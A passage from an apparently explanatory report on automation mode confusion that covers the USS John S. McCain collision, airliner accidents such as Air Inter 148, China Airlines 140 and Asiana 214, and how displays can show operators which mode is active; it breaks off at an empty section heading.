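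The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, often chose backup mode because he distrusted the automation. The system issued alerts on 63 occasions that August, most of them about the steering, and the crew cleared most of them quickly. At about 04:35 on the morning of the collision, after another false alarm, he ordered the helmsman to switch the steering to backup mode. The manual on board was three years out of date, and Miller and colleagues found that neither he nor the Navy clearly understood the risk.

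### From the transfer to the collision

At 05:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was having trouble controlling steering and speed at the same time. The helmsman was holding one to four degrees of right rudder to compensate for currents, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. Sanchez ordered the crew to split the work, so that the helmsman would keep steering while a sailor at the lee helm took over the engines.

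The ship had two propeller shafts, and the crew had to transfer control of each one separately through a drop-down menu. The petty officer in charge of the two sailors transferred control of the left shaft to the lee helm. Before he could transfer the right one, control of steering also went there. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, quoted in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, control of steering changed stations at 05:20:39 and the mode changed from backup manual to computer-assisted.

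Nobody has established who caused the transfer. The three sailors at the consoles all denied touching anything that could have transferred steering control, and the system's logs showed no malfunction. The NTSB, whose findings appear in full in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, concluded that someone most likely used the lee helm to take control without any action at the helm. This was possible only because the steering was in backup mode.

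The rudders moved from three degrees right to the centre. Nobody at the lee helm knew they had control of the steering, so nobody restored the correction, and the ship began to drift left. The helmsman moved his wheel a little each way, got no response and reported a loss of steering. His test worked as a confirmation check because it showed within seconds that he did not have control, but it did not show who did.

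A small box on each sailor's screen named the station in control, in green text only slightly larger than the type in an ordinary document, and neither sailor noticed it. By now the steering was in computer-assisted mode, in which both sailors normally had to press a button to transfer it. That safeguard had not been in place when steering was transferred by accident, and it may have made transferring it back harder.

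#### One engine slows down

The petty officer broke off the transfer to announce the emergency over the ship's intercom. The lee helmsman told investigators that he completed the transfer himself, "real quick". During the transfer the throttles had become un-ganged, so the controls for the two shafts no longer moved together. The lee helmsman remembered ticking a box to rejoin them, but the Navy and the NTSB both found that they stayed separate.

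When an officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman moved only the left throttle. The left shaft slowed to 44 revolutions per minute while the right one kept turning at 87. With more thrust on the right, the ship turned left faster, and its course changed by more than 45 degrees in 79 seconds. Sanchez could see that the rudders were centred and could not understand why the ship was turning.

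The NTSB found that the bridge team was not checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders, so they missed the mismatch. They were concentrating on the steering, which had given them so many alarms before.

#### Aft steering takes over

An officer then ordered aft steering to take control. The helm and aft steering each had a large red override button that transferred steering control to that station. At 05:23:01 a sailor at aft steering pressed the one there. Aft steering was already set to 33 degrees left rudder, which its helmsman did not know, and the rudders swung hard left as soon as he took over. The same error occurred at Nogales, where the setting controlled a fuel valve.

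Miller and colleagues report that a sailor on the bridge then pressed the helm's red button, thinking it would send control to aft steering, but it took control back to the bridge. Aft steering regained control at 05:23:27. Professional Mariner, however, reports that nobody pressed the button on the bridge. In both accounts, many of the crew misunderstood what the button did. The rudders moved to the right less than a minute before the collision.

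The NTSB concluded that pressing the override button at the helm when the helmsman first reported the problem would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. The *McCain*'s override button worked, but the crew misunderstood which way it transferred control. Miller and colleagues could not establish how the misunderstanding arose. A label such as "take steering here" would have shown the direction, which is not clear from a large red button alone.

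### Training, oversight and design

The Navy and the NTSB agreed that the crew did not understand their console well enough. They disagreed about who was responsible for that and how much the console's design mattered.

The Navy attributed the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" in its conclusions, published in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). It named poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor. It also criticised the captain, who had wanted his sailors to get more rest, for rejecting advice from three of his officers to bring the larger, more specialised watch team on duty early.

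The Navy also faulted the crew's basic seamanship. The Naval Safety Command describes a bridge team so absorbed in the apparent steering failure that they lost track of the ships around them. They did not radio the tanker or sound the five short blasts that warn of a possible collision. According to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, a separate inquiry by Singapore's transport ministry found a "series of missteps" by the destroyer's crew and said that the tanker's crew had not done enough to avoid the accident.

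The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective operational oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It listed backup manual mode, the crew's loss of situational awareness and their failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering as contributing factors. It also found that the design of the touchscreen controls had "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

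The transfer itself is hard to blame on a failure to follow procedures, because the NTSB found that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations. According to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, the Navy's technical manual did not fully explain how to split steering and thrust between stations in backup mode, and it did not mention the button that joined the throttles. The chief petty officer responsible for training the crew had received at most an hour's instruction on the system. He and Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

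The Navy's explanation is stronger for the three minutes after the transfer. The crew had a procedure for lost steering but did not follow it properly, and officers could have seen on the lee helmsman's screen that only one engine had slowed. Fatigue made this harder. The lee helmsman said he had not slept the night before, and the 14 people on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep in the previous 24 hours. Such a shortage of sleep is also a matter for the Navy's oversight, although the captain had been trying to give his crew more rest.

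Other destroyers had used the same system for years without a major accident, which shows that crews could manage it. But in later instructions to destroyer captains, the Navy warned that the system created "the potential for inadvertent transfer of control or loss of awareness of control location". It also required captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system, which is what Sanchez had ordered. The NTSB criticised his timing, because he had changed the arrangement of critical controls with other ships close by.

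The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* recommends that destroyers stay in computer-assisted modes except in emergencies. This would keep the two-person safeguard in place during normal steering. It would also require captains to trust an automated system that had been giving false alarms, so the Navy would have to make the system more reliable for the rule to work in practice. Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision* also includes a recommendation that the Navy apply the principles of ASTM F1166, a standard for designing ships around the people who operate them, to its steering and control systems.

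### Touchscreens and physical throttles

On the *McCain*'s touchscreen, each throttle was a slider that felt the same at every setting. Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* quotes the NTSB's view that this "deprived the lee helmsman of tactile feedback" when the throttles were mismatched. The NTSB also called the separate transfer of each shaft "unnecessarily complex".

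A sailor who pulls back only one of two side-by-side physical levers can feel that the other hasn't moved. Colleagues across the bridge can also see that the levers are in different positions, which matters because the NTSB found that nobody was checking the lee helmsman's work. Levers are also harder to move by accident than touchscreen controls. A former Navy technician told Miller and colleagues that technicians sometimes disabled the touchscreen so that accidental taps would not move the rudder, leaving sailors to steer with the wheel.

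Touchscreens have advantages too. One screen can hold many functions, and the Navy expected the new system to let as few as three sailors navigate a destroyer from the bridge. A slider on a screen can also copy the setting of the station it takes over from. An ordinary lever stays where someone last left it, so the crew has to match it by hand before a transfer. The Nogales station had physical levers, and their positions caused the trouble. Motors that keep the idle station's levers matched to the active ones would solve this, but they add machinery that can fail.

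In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would return to physical throttles on destroyers with the touchscreen system. Sailors had overwhelmingly preferred physical controls in a fleet survey. The survey is good evidence of what they found comfortable, but it does not measure how many errors they made with each type of control. The Navy's ship engineering command planned to install the throttles as a kit and did not expect to need a major maintenance period, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019).

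A spokeswoman for the command told Task & Purpose that anyone on the bridge would be able to see mismatched levers immediately, and that a mechanical lock would hold the two levers together. The throttles would complement the touchscreen controls. The USS *Ramage* was to receive the first set in the summer of 2020. In late 2019, the Navy planned to refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years and to fit the throttles to new ones.

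Progress has been slower than the talk of a simple kit suggested. In May 2023, sailors from the USS *Fitzgerald* trained in a laboratory on the version with physical throttles, which their own ship was not due to get until the following year (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). By May 2025, the Navy was also introducing new government-owned steering and propulsion software, starting with the USS *Delbert D. Black* (Ell, 2025, *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*). Neither article gives the number of destroyers that have received physical throttles.

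The new software is meant to reduce the differences between ships' control systems, though the Navy was still supporting two older types alongside it in 2025. Such differences contributed to the collision. The *McCain*'s lee helmsman had come from a cruiser with a very different console. The Naval Safety Command counted more than 20 types of console across the fleet.

Physical throttles would have made it much easier to notice that one engine had not slowed. But they would not have stopped the steering from moving to the lee helm in backup mode, or the rudders from swinging left when aft steering took over. Preventing those errors calls for changes to how control is transferred between stations.

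### Unmatched positions and uncertain control

At Nogales and on the *McCain*, a control position that had been harmless while a station was inactive became a command when that station took over. The payload console's lever closed the fuel valve, and the setting at aft steering turned the rudders 33 degrees left. Nobody had chosen either command for the situation. Operators who know they have just taken control have some reason to check the positions of their levers, but the sailor at the *McCain*'s lee helm did not know he was steering.

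The crews also had no obvious sign of which station had control. The pilot at Nogales knew that he had switched consoles, but with a blank display he could not tell whether the second one was working. On the *McCain*, information about which station had control was available but easy to miss. In both cases the operators suspected an equipment failure, with good reason, because the Nogales consoles had locked up nine times in three months and the *McCain*'s system had produced 63 alerts in a month. The Naval Safety Command describes the same bias on another ship, where earlier steering trouble led the crew to blame the steering for a compass fault.

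A transfer of control would be much harder to miss if both stations made a sound and displayed a large message naming the function and its new location, rather than a line of small green text. The *McCain*'s helmsman and lee helmsman were at neighbouring consoles. If they had known at 05:20:39 that steering had moved from one console to the other, they would have had more than three minutes to move it back.

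## How an automated system changes mode

The crew of the *McCain* lost track of which console was steering the ship. Airline pilots can also lose track of their automation, because the autopilot and the autothrottle (which sets engine thrust) change mode for many reasons besides a pilot's command. Airliner autoflight systems are the best documented systems of this kind. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical path, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008).

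### What can trigger a change

The simplest trigger is direct selection, in which the pilot presses a button and the mode engages at once, but even this can surprise a crew. In February 2007 the crew of a Boeing 757 selected "flight level change" to descend to 6,100 feet. That mode takes the aircraft to the selected altitude without applying any height limits along the way. The aircraft was at about 9,400 feet when the captain noticed that it should still have been at 10,000. The same month, a DC-9 first officer cruising at 34,000 feet cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb. Neither pilot noticed until an alert sounded at 34,250 feet.

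An armed mode is selected in advance and engages when the aircraft reaches a certain position or altitude. For example, a pilot can select the radio beam that leads to a runway while the aircraft is still off to one side. The autopilot keeps flying the old heading until the aircraft reaches the beam, then turns to follow it. Similarly, a pilot can select an altitude and start a climb. Near that altitude, the autopilot changes to a mode that levels the aircraft, and then to another that holds it level.

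Other mode changes start with the system itself. In December 2007 a Boeing 737 was turning onto an assigned heading when it hit the wake of an aircraft ahead. The turbulence made the system drop out of the mode that was following the heading, as Rosenkrans recounts from the captain's report. The pilots found out when a controller corrected them, about 70 degrees off course. In September 1993 the automatic flight system of a Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti began a go-around (an abandoned landing) that the crew had not asked for. The pilot held the throttles back by hand and continued the landing, but one lever slipped from his grip and moved to full thrust, and the aircraft swerved off the runway into a lagoon, according to the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus 300B4-622R*.

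Modes can also be coupled, so that changing one changes another. An aircraft can control its speed with the engines or by raising and lowering its nose. If the autothrottle holds the speed, the autopilot can hold a rate of climb. If the engines run at a fixed power, the autopilot has to use the nose to hold the speed, so it can't also hold a rate of climb. In 1979 the captain of a DC-10 over Luxembourg set a speed of 320 knots and, the NTSB thought, may also have pulled the knob. Pulling it switched the autothrottle from fixed power to speed control, which in turn switched the autopilot from holding speed to holding a rate of climb. The engines could not sustain that climb in thinner air, so the autopilot kept raising the nose until the aircraft stalled, with its wings at too steep an angle to the air to hold it up.

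Finally, a protection acts to keep the machine within safe limits, whatever the operator has ordered. On the Airbus A300, a protection called alpha floor commands full thrust when the wings approach a stall.

### What trained pilots did not know

Pilots learn these rules in training, but Sarter and Woods found in their simulator experiment that pilots do not always know them well enough to predict a mode change. Boeing's researchers found similar gaps, with some pilots wrongly assuming that every vertical navigation mode took its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan.

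In another simulator experiment, reported in 1995, researchers triggered changes in the vertical mode that the pilots had not commanded. The display announced each change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path. Twelve pilots are too few to estimate how often this would happen in airline flying, and these changes were harder to anticipate than ones that follow the system's usual rules. Still, the result suggests that it is risky to rely on a correct display alone.

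### One knob, two units: Air Inter 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg struck a mountain more than ten nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The main source is the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

The crew had planned to follow a radio beam towards the opposite end of the runway and then land by sight in the direction in use. They accepted a different approach to avoid a delay, which left them little time to line up the aircraft, configure it for landing and start down. The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On the autopilot panel, one knob set either an angle in degrees or a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, and a button switched between the two. The panel's window showed a 3.3-degree descent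 as "-3.3". According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the same window showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". A small label near the digits named the active mode.

The decimal point distinguished two very different descents. One knot is about 101 feet per minute, so an aircraft with a ground speed of 145 knots covers roughly 14,700 feet each minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.058, so descending at that angle loses about 850 feet per minute. Entered as a vertical speed, the same two digits command 3,300 feet per minute, almost four times as fast, on a path nearly 13 degrees below the horizontal.

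The aircraft started down from 5,000 feet in the right place, but at about 3,300 feet per minute. It hit the mountain about 45 seconds later at 2,620 feet, where it would normally have been at 4,300 feet, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*.

Investigators never proved that the crew had confused the two modes. In its chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident*, the Commission wrote that it could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so steeply. It found it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the vertical mode, because they forgot to change it or failed to change it properly, or set the wrong value. It thought a fault in the panel was very improbable, even though another A320's panel corrupted a value on its way to the autopilot later that year. Mode confusion is therefore the leading hypothesis, though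 some later summaries present it with more confidence than the Commission did.

Whichever explanation is right, the crew had about 45 seconds to notice the descent. The aircraft was descending at four times the normal rate, its nose was unusually low and it was speeding up. The Commission gave several unranked reasons why the crew missed these signs. The two pilots, who had never met before that day, barely communicated. They left out many of the required call-outs and did not check their height against their distance from the airport. Both were concentrating on lining up with the runway and had left the descent to the autopilot. The Commission also criticised the cockpit design, which it found suitable for normal flying but inadequate for alerting a crew to a wrong setting.

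The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system either. French rules did not require one, and Air Inter had tried early versions in the 1970s and rejected them because of frequent false alarms. The FAA reports that the investigators thought such a system would most likely have prevented the accident. European rules later required it on nearly all airliners.

#### What changed on the A320

The French aviation authority quickly warned airlines about confusing the two modes. The Commission approved this step a month after the crash, according to its *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*. Airbus then added two zeros to the vertical speed display, so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300". No regulator issued an airworthiness directive, the legal order that forces owners to modify their aircraft.

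In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the Commission had asked for more than this. It wanted the target value shown on the main flight display, where pilots would see it beside the aircraft's response, and it wanted the symbols for the two modes to be easier to tell apart.

The extra zeros make it hard for a pilot who looks at the display window to confuse the two settings. They help less when the pilot turns the knob while thinking about something else, because the same knob still sets both quantities. Separate knobs would also help the pilot tell the settings apart by touch, but they would add another control to a crowded panel.

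### A crew against its autopilot: China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994 an Airbus A300 from Taipei crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to the timings in the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the impact came 100 seconds after the first unintended mode change.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At 11:14:05 Universal Time, at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path. The captain told him to disengage the mode, then warned him twice more that it was still active. The mode was hard to disengage because pressing the land mode button, the obvious choice for a pilot who wants to land, would not cancel a go-around on the A300. The pilot had to select some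 other mode first.

Thirteen seconds after the go-around lever was triggered, someone engaged both autopilots. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began commanding a climb while the first officer kept pushing the control column forward to get back down to the glide path.

The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the horizontal stabiliser in the tail. The stabiliser can also tilt, and has about three times the elevators' area. As the first officer pushed the elevators towards nose-down, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser the other way to compensate. Within about 18 seconds it moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The first officer tried the switches that normally relieve the force on the column by moving the stabiliser, but they did not work while the autopilot was on.

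A push of more than 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the A300's autopilot in most modes, but no amount of force would do so in land or go-around mode. The manual warned that a pilot who resisted the autopilot in these two modes could put the aircraft dangerously out of balance. But the wheel and indicator that showed the stabiliser's position were out of the pilots' line of sight in a dark cockpit, and the sound that signalled its movement was designed to stay off while the autopilot was flying.

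The autopilots were on for only about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed where they had left it after they were off. The first officer had reduced thrust, so the aircraft slowed, its nose rose, and at about 570 feet alpha floor commanded full thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. At 11:15:02 the captain took over without knowing the stabiliser's position and could not hold the nose down. He decided to go around, which meant adding more thrust. The aircraft pitched up to about 53 degrees, stalled at around 1,700 feet and fell to the ground beside the runway.

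The captain noticed the mode and named it several times, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or what overriding the autopilot would do. It also found that unclear descriptions in the Airbus manual had contributed to this. The Commission listed twelve causal factors, including the crew's decision to continue the approach, poor coordination between the pilots, and the position of the go-around lever, which a pilot could trigger while moving the throttles normally.

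#### Three warnings and an optional repair

Other crews had struggled against the same automation and survived. In 1985 the crew of an A300 tried to keep descending after the autopilot had levelled off at the selected altitude, and the nose eventually rose to 24 degrees. In 1989 a captain approaching Helsinki triggered the go-around lever by accident, as at Nagoya, and the aircraft pitched up more than 35 degrees before he turned the trim wheel by hand and recovered. Near Moscow in 1991 an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots. It stalled and climbed again several times before the crew regained control. They believed throughout that the autopilot was still engaged.

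Airbus had designed a fix by June 1993, a change to the flight computers that would let a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classified the change as "recommended", and China Airlines postponed it until the computers next needed repair. The aircraft was above 400 feet throughout the struggle with the autopilot, so the change would have applied. The Japanese investigators listed its absence as a cause, as well as the failure of Airbus and the French authorities to make it compulsory sooner.

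After the crash, France ordered the modification in August 1994 and allowed 24 months for it. China Airlines had modified its fleet by 7 September. In November the FAA gave American operators 60 days, and in December Airbus reclassified the modification as mandatory.

### An autothrottle on hold: Asiana 214

Unlike the autopilot at Nagoya, which stayed on when the crew overrode it, the autothrottle of a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco on 6 July 2013 stopped controlling the aircraft's speed after a pilot overrode it. The pilot did not notice, and the aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of its 291 passengers died.

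The pilot flying was an experienced captain with only 33.5 hours in the 777. The captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor (Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*). The weather was clear, but the radio beam that guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves. Five miles out, they were about 450 feet too high. The pilot's next selections switched off the automatic speed control in a few steps.

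| Pilot's action | Effect on the automation |
|---|---|
| Set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, in case he had to abandon the landing | None yet, because the autopilot was holding a rate of descent |
| Selected flight level change, expecting a faster descent | The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the nose rose and thrust increased for a climb |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles to idle | The autothrottle changed to HOLD and stopped controlling speed |
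| Set a target speed of 137 knots | None, because the autothrottle was still in HOLD |

Each response followed the system's rules. The system entered HOLD because the pilot moved the throttles to stop an unexpected climb, not because he selected that mode. He had not announced that he was selecting flight level change, and his instructor was probably busy setting the flaps, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The word "HOLD" appeared in green on the pilots' displays, but none of the three men in the cockpit noticed it.

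At 500 feet, where airline rules required a check that the approach was stable, the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots but still slowing. The engines were idling and the aircraft was descending too fast, and either of these should have led the crew to abandon the landing. Nobody pushed the throttles forward until 28 seconds after the speed fell below the target. By then the aircraft was below 100 feet and could not climb away in time.

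#### Protection that depended on the mode

The pilot believed that the autothrottle was always working, and he had some reason to. The 777 has a protection, which pilots call "wake-up", that switches the autothrottle on if the speed stays too low for one second. For this landing the threshold was about 124 knots. *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, by the NTSB investigator Roger Cox, explains that wake-up does not function in HOLD. Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust by hand without first disconnecting the autothrottle. Informa Markets describes this as a paradox, because an autothrottle that the pilot had completely disconnected would have switched itself on at low speed, but one still connected in HOLD would not.

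A second rule, which the 777's manuals did not mention, might have saved the aircraft. With the autopilot off, turning off both pilots' flight directors (the guidance bars on their displays) would have returned the autothrottle to speed control. Asiana crews had an informal habit of turning both off and then one back on. On this flight, the two switches were never off at the same time, according to the NTSB board presentation *Operational Factors*.

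Many of the other Boeing 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know the autothrottle could become dormant in this way. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, and the training slides left it out. One Asiana instructor had seen it happen several times in flight and taught it to his students, including the pilot of flight 214. FlightGlobal reported that the pilot still told investigators he was "astonished" that the aircraft had not maintained its speed. He had been taught about the problem but could not use that knowledge during the flight, like the pilots in the Sarter and Woods experiment who could explain the autothrottle only afterwards.

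#### The argument over blame

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the automation to keep it from falling too low. The airline wanted the autothrottle to maintain speed even in HOLD. KQED reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing replied that the crew had "numerous cues", according to AINonline (2014).

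The NTSB's probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally lost automatic speed control, monitored airspeed inadequately and delayed abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation, the manuals, the training and fatigue as contributing factors. Boeing's case is strong for the last half-minute, because a pilot can read an airspeed indicator without understanding HOLD, but weaker for the earlier selections, because so many trained pilots shared the misunderstanding.

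The NTSB asked the FAA to require better 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed and for low-speed warnings better suited to landing. The existing warning was designed for cruising flight and came too late. None of these recommendations included a specific change to HOLD.

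### Simpler modes and fewer surprises

Designers can give pilots fewer rules to remember by reducing the number of modes. In the 2000s Boeing presented a concept for a future autopilot with seven modes instead of about 25. Approach, landing, go-around and even taxiing would use the same modes as the rest of the flight, and the display would describe what the aircraft was doing with words such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". It was still a concept when Rosenkrans described it in 2008, with no record in airline service. Having fewer modes does not by itself remove complexity, because a mode that covers several situations may behave differently in each, and the pilot then has to remember those differences.

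Another approach is to make each input always have the same effect. The Air Inter knob breaks this rule, and so does the Nagoya autopilot, which a firm push would disconnect in most modes but not all. The Nagoya inconsistency was more dangerous because a pilot could learn on ordinary flights that a push disconnects the autopilot, and meet the exception only in an emergency close to the ground. Under American and European certification rules revised in 2006, manufacturers should now consider confusable knobs and switches that select several kinds of target.

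Limits on uncommanded changes are harder to set. In 2003, a U.S. industry and government safety team recommended that automation should tolerate errors or at least alert the crew when the selected mode conflicts with the aircraft's speed and height. Such an alert might have helped at San Francisco, where the pilot chose a mode that would make the aircraft climb while he was trying to land. It would also have to stay silent during a go-around, when the crew wants to climb. Researchers at NASA and the manufacturer Rockwell Collins have used mathematical checks to find hidden modes and ignored inputs before an autopilot flies.

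Asiana 214 is the best argument for letting automation sometimes act without asking. The crew did not respond to the falling airspeed for 28 seconds, and a protection that waited for their consent would have depended on attention they lacked. Stall protections exist for crews in that position.

At Nagoya, though, alpha floor engaged automatically and made things worse. It applied full thrust, the standard response to the risk of a stall, but because the stabiliser was badly tilted, the extra thrust raised the nose beyond the pilots' control. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission therefore asked Airbus to review how alpha floor behaves when the aircraft is out of balance, and to add a function that would prevent that condition. It also wanted a direct warning when the stabiliser kept moving or neared its limit, which would give the crew a chance to act before an automatic protection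 engaged.

Designers face a similar difficulty in deciding how automation should respond when a pilot resists it. The A300's autopilot stayed on and worked against the pilot, while the 777's autothrottle yielded, as intended, and left nothing controlling the speed. Either response is unsafe if the pilot believes the opposite has happened. Yielding is usually better because it leaves one controller instead of two, but the system must then make it obvious that the pilot is now in control.

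Even that choice may need an exception near the ground. The Airbus modification let a push disconnect the autopilot only above 400 feet, whereas the NTSB and the Japanese investigators both wanted it to do so at any height. A limit guards against an accidental push during an automatic landing in fog, which could leave the pilot a few seconds to take over an aircraft he cannot see out of. But it also requires the pilot to remember, at a critical moment, that the same push no longer disconnects the autopilot.

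## Showing which mode is active

An autopilot that gives way to its pilot is safe only if the pilot notices it has. A mode annunciation is the display, sound or touch signal that indicates to an operator which mode is active or armed. In an airliner, it is mainly a strip of short labels across the top of each pilot's main flight display. Boeing shows active modes in green and armed modes in smaller white letters underneath, and draws a green box around a new mode for its first ten seconds.

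On Asiana 214, the mode strip worked as designed, but nobody in the cockpit noticed the word "HOLD". Operators need more than a correct label to know what the automation is doing.

### What the operator needs to know

An operator who has ordered a drone to climb from 5,000 to 10,000 feet needs to know that the active mode is "climb" and whether "level off at 10,000" is armed. If the display doesn't show the armed mode, the operator can't tell whether the drone will stop at 10,000 feet, and may find out only when it climbs past that height.

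An operator cannot tell from a mode's name alone how the drone will fly. In a climb, the drone may hold either its speed or its rate of climb, and an operator who sees only the word "climb" has to remember which applies. The DC-10 over Luxembourg stalled because its autopilot was holding a rate of climb. A display can show whether the drone is set to hold speed or rate of climb, and the altitude at which it will level off.

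The operator also needs to know when the mode has just changed. The label "altitude hold" looks the same one second after the change as it does an hour later, so it doesn't alert an operator who was looking elsewhere. Boeing's green box helps for ten seconds, but a pilot who spends those seconds searching for the runway will miss it. A chime would alert that pilot, but an airliner changes mode many times on an ordinary flight, and people soon stop noticing a chime that sounds every time. It makes more sense to reserve sound for changes that the operator did not order or that remove a protection the operator may be relying on.

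### Labels, lights, sounds and moving controls

Each way of showing a mode suits some of these needs better than others. The table compares these methods by how they work, not by trial results.

| Means | What it does well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Text label | Names the exact mode, active or armed | The operator has to look, read and know what the name implies |
| Lit button | Puts the indication on the control that changes the mode | Easy to miss when the operator is looking outside |
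| Sound | Reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere | Over in a moment, and ignored if it sounds often |
| Moving control | Shows by sight and touch what the automation is ordering | A control that stays still may be steady or disconnected |
| Resisting control | Reaches the operator at the moment they act | The operator may simply push harder |
| Predicted path | Shows where the present mode will take the vehicle | Wrong if the mode changes on the way |
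| Demand beside response | Shows whether the machine is following its orders | Does not show why it isn't |

The lamp in a mode button should be lit only while the system is in that mode. If the lamp comes on when the operator presses the button, it shows only that the button was pressed. The system may have rejected the command, or may have left the mode since.

Aircraft makers disagree about whether throttle levers should move under automatic control. Boeing's autothrottle moves the levers as it changes the thrust, so a pilot with a hand on them can feel what it is doing. On the Airbus A320 and later types, the levers stay in a fixed notch while the thrust varies, so the pilot has to read the engine displays. Moving levers give the pilot more information, but in the San Francisco crash they stayed at idle, where a working autothrottle would also put them during a steep descent. Ships can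 have moving levers too. Kongsberg's *Autopilot M100*, a fact sheet for a marine autopilot, lists motorised levers that smooth the change between manual and automatic control.

Resistance in a control is harder to overlook because the operator feels it while giving an order, but the operator still needs to be told what it means. The first officer at Nagoya could feel that the control column was heavy, and he responded by trying to relieve the force and continuing to push.

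A demand-and-response display shows what the operator has ordered beside what the machine is actually doing. ABB's *A Human-centered User Experience* describes a ship's overhead screen that does this during manoeuvring. For each thruster, a propeller unit that can swivel to steer the ship, the screen shows the set point and actual value of the steering angle and propeller speed. At sea it changes to a combined steering angle and power, which is simpler to read but less useful to someone who suspects that one thruster is not following its set point.

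A response display can have modes of its own. JRC's *AlphaRiverPilot MFS QuickRef Manual* (2024) describes a steering system for river vessels in which a single feedback bar shows the rudder's actual position in degrees when a person is steering and the rate of turn in degrees per minute when the autopilot is steering. The bar always shows the quantity under control, because a person at the tiller orders a rudder angle and the autopilot steers by rate of turn. But a reading of ten could mean ten degrees of rudder or a turn of ten degrees per minute, and a helmsman who is wrong about the mode will misread the display that might have corrected him. The Air Inter crew's panel had the same weakness, because it used one window for two units.

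### Where pilots look

Researchers can measure whether pilots use mode labels by recording their eye movements. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens did this in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator, with events designed to test how well they understood the automation. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and what they did, and examined what they knew about the system.

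The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had actually engaged, and often missed changes the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode label but did not think through what it meant for the aircraft.

A larger or brighter label might help with the first two problems, but not with the last, because those pilots had already seen the label. The study attributed the trouble partly to indications that showed too little and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complicated modes. The 1995 experiment with uncommanded mode changes supports the same conclusion.

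Pilots understandably neglect the mode label, because it usually confirms what they already expect. Speed and altitude change all the time, and a pilot who ignores them is soon in trouble. Skipping the mode label causes no trouble until it shows a mode the pilot did not expect.

Many airlines try to counter this by requiring pilots to read each mode change aloud, which forces at least one of them to look. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tested how well this works in *Mode Monitoring and Call-outs* (2006) by tracking both pilots' gaze, recording their call-outs and measuring aircraft performance during simulated airline flights. The crews very rarely monitored and announced the modes as the procedures required. Yet the researchers found no apparent harm to safety or performance, and suggested that the pilots kept track of the modes in other ways.

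The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. A pilot who has just pressed a button, felt the aircraft level off and seen the altitude settle has good evidence of the mode without reading its label. But when the automation does something the pilot doesn't expect, the aircraft's behaviour is a late warning, and Sarter and her colleagues built their scenario around such events. On this reading, low compliance on uneventful flights is weak evidence that pilots can do without the labels, and stronger evidence that an airline cannot rely on call-outs to make its pilots look at them.

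Eye-tracking is also a limited measure of awareness because it only shows where the eye was pointing. A pilot can look at "HOLD" without taking it in, or know the mode without having looked at the label for ten minutes.

### Displays that explain what a mode will do

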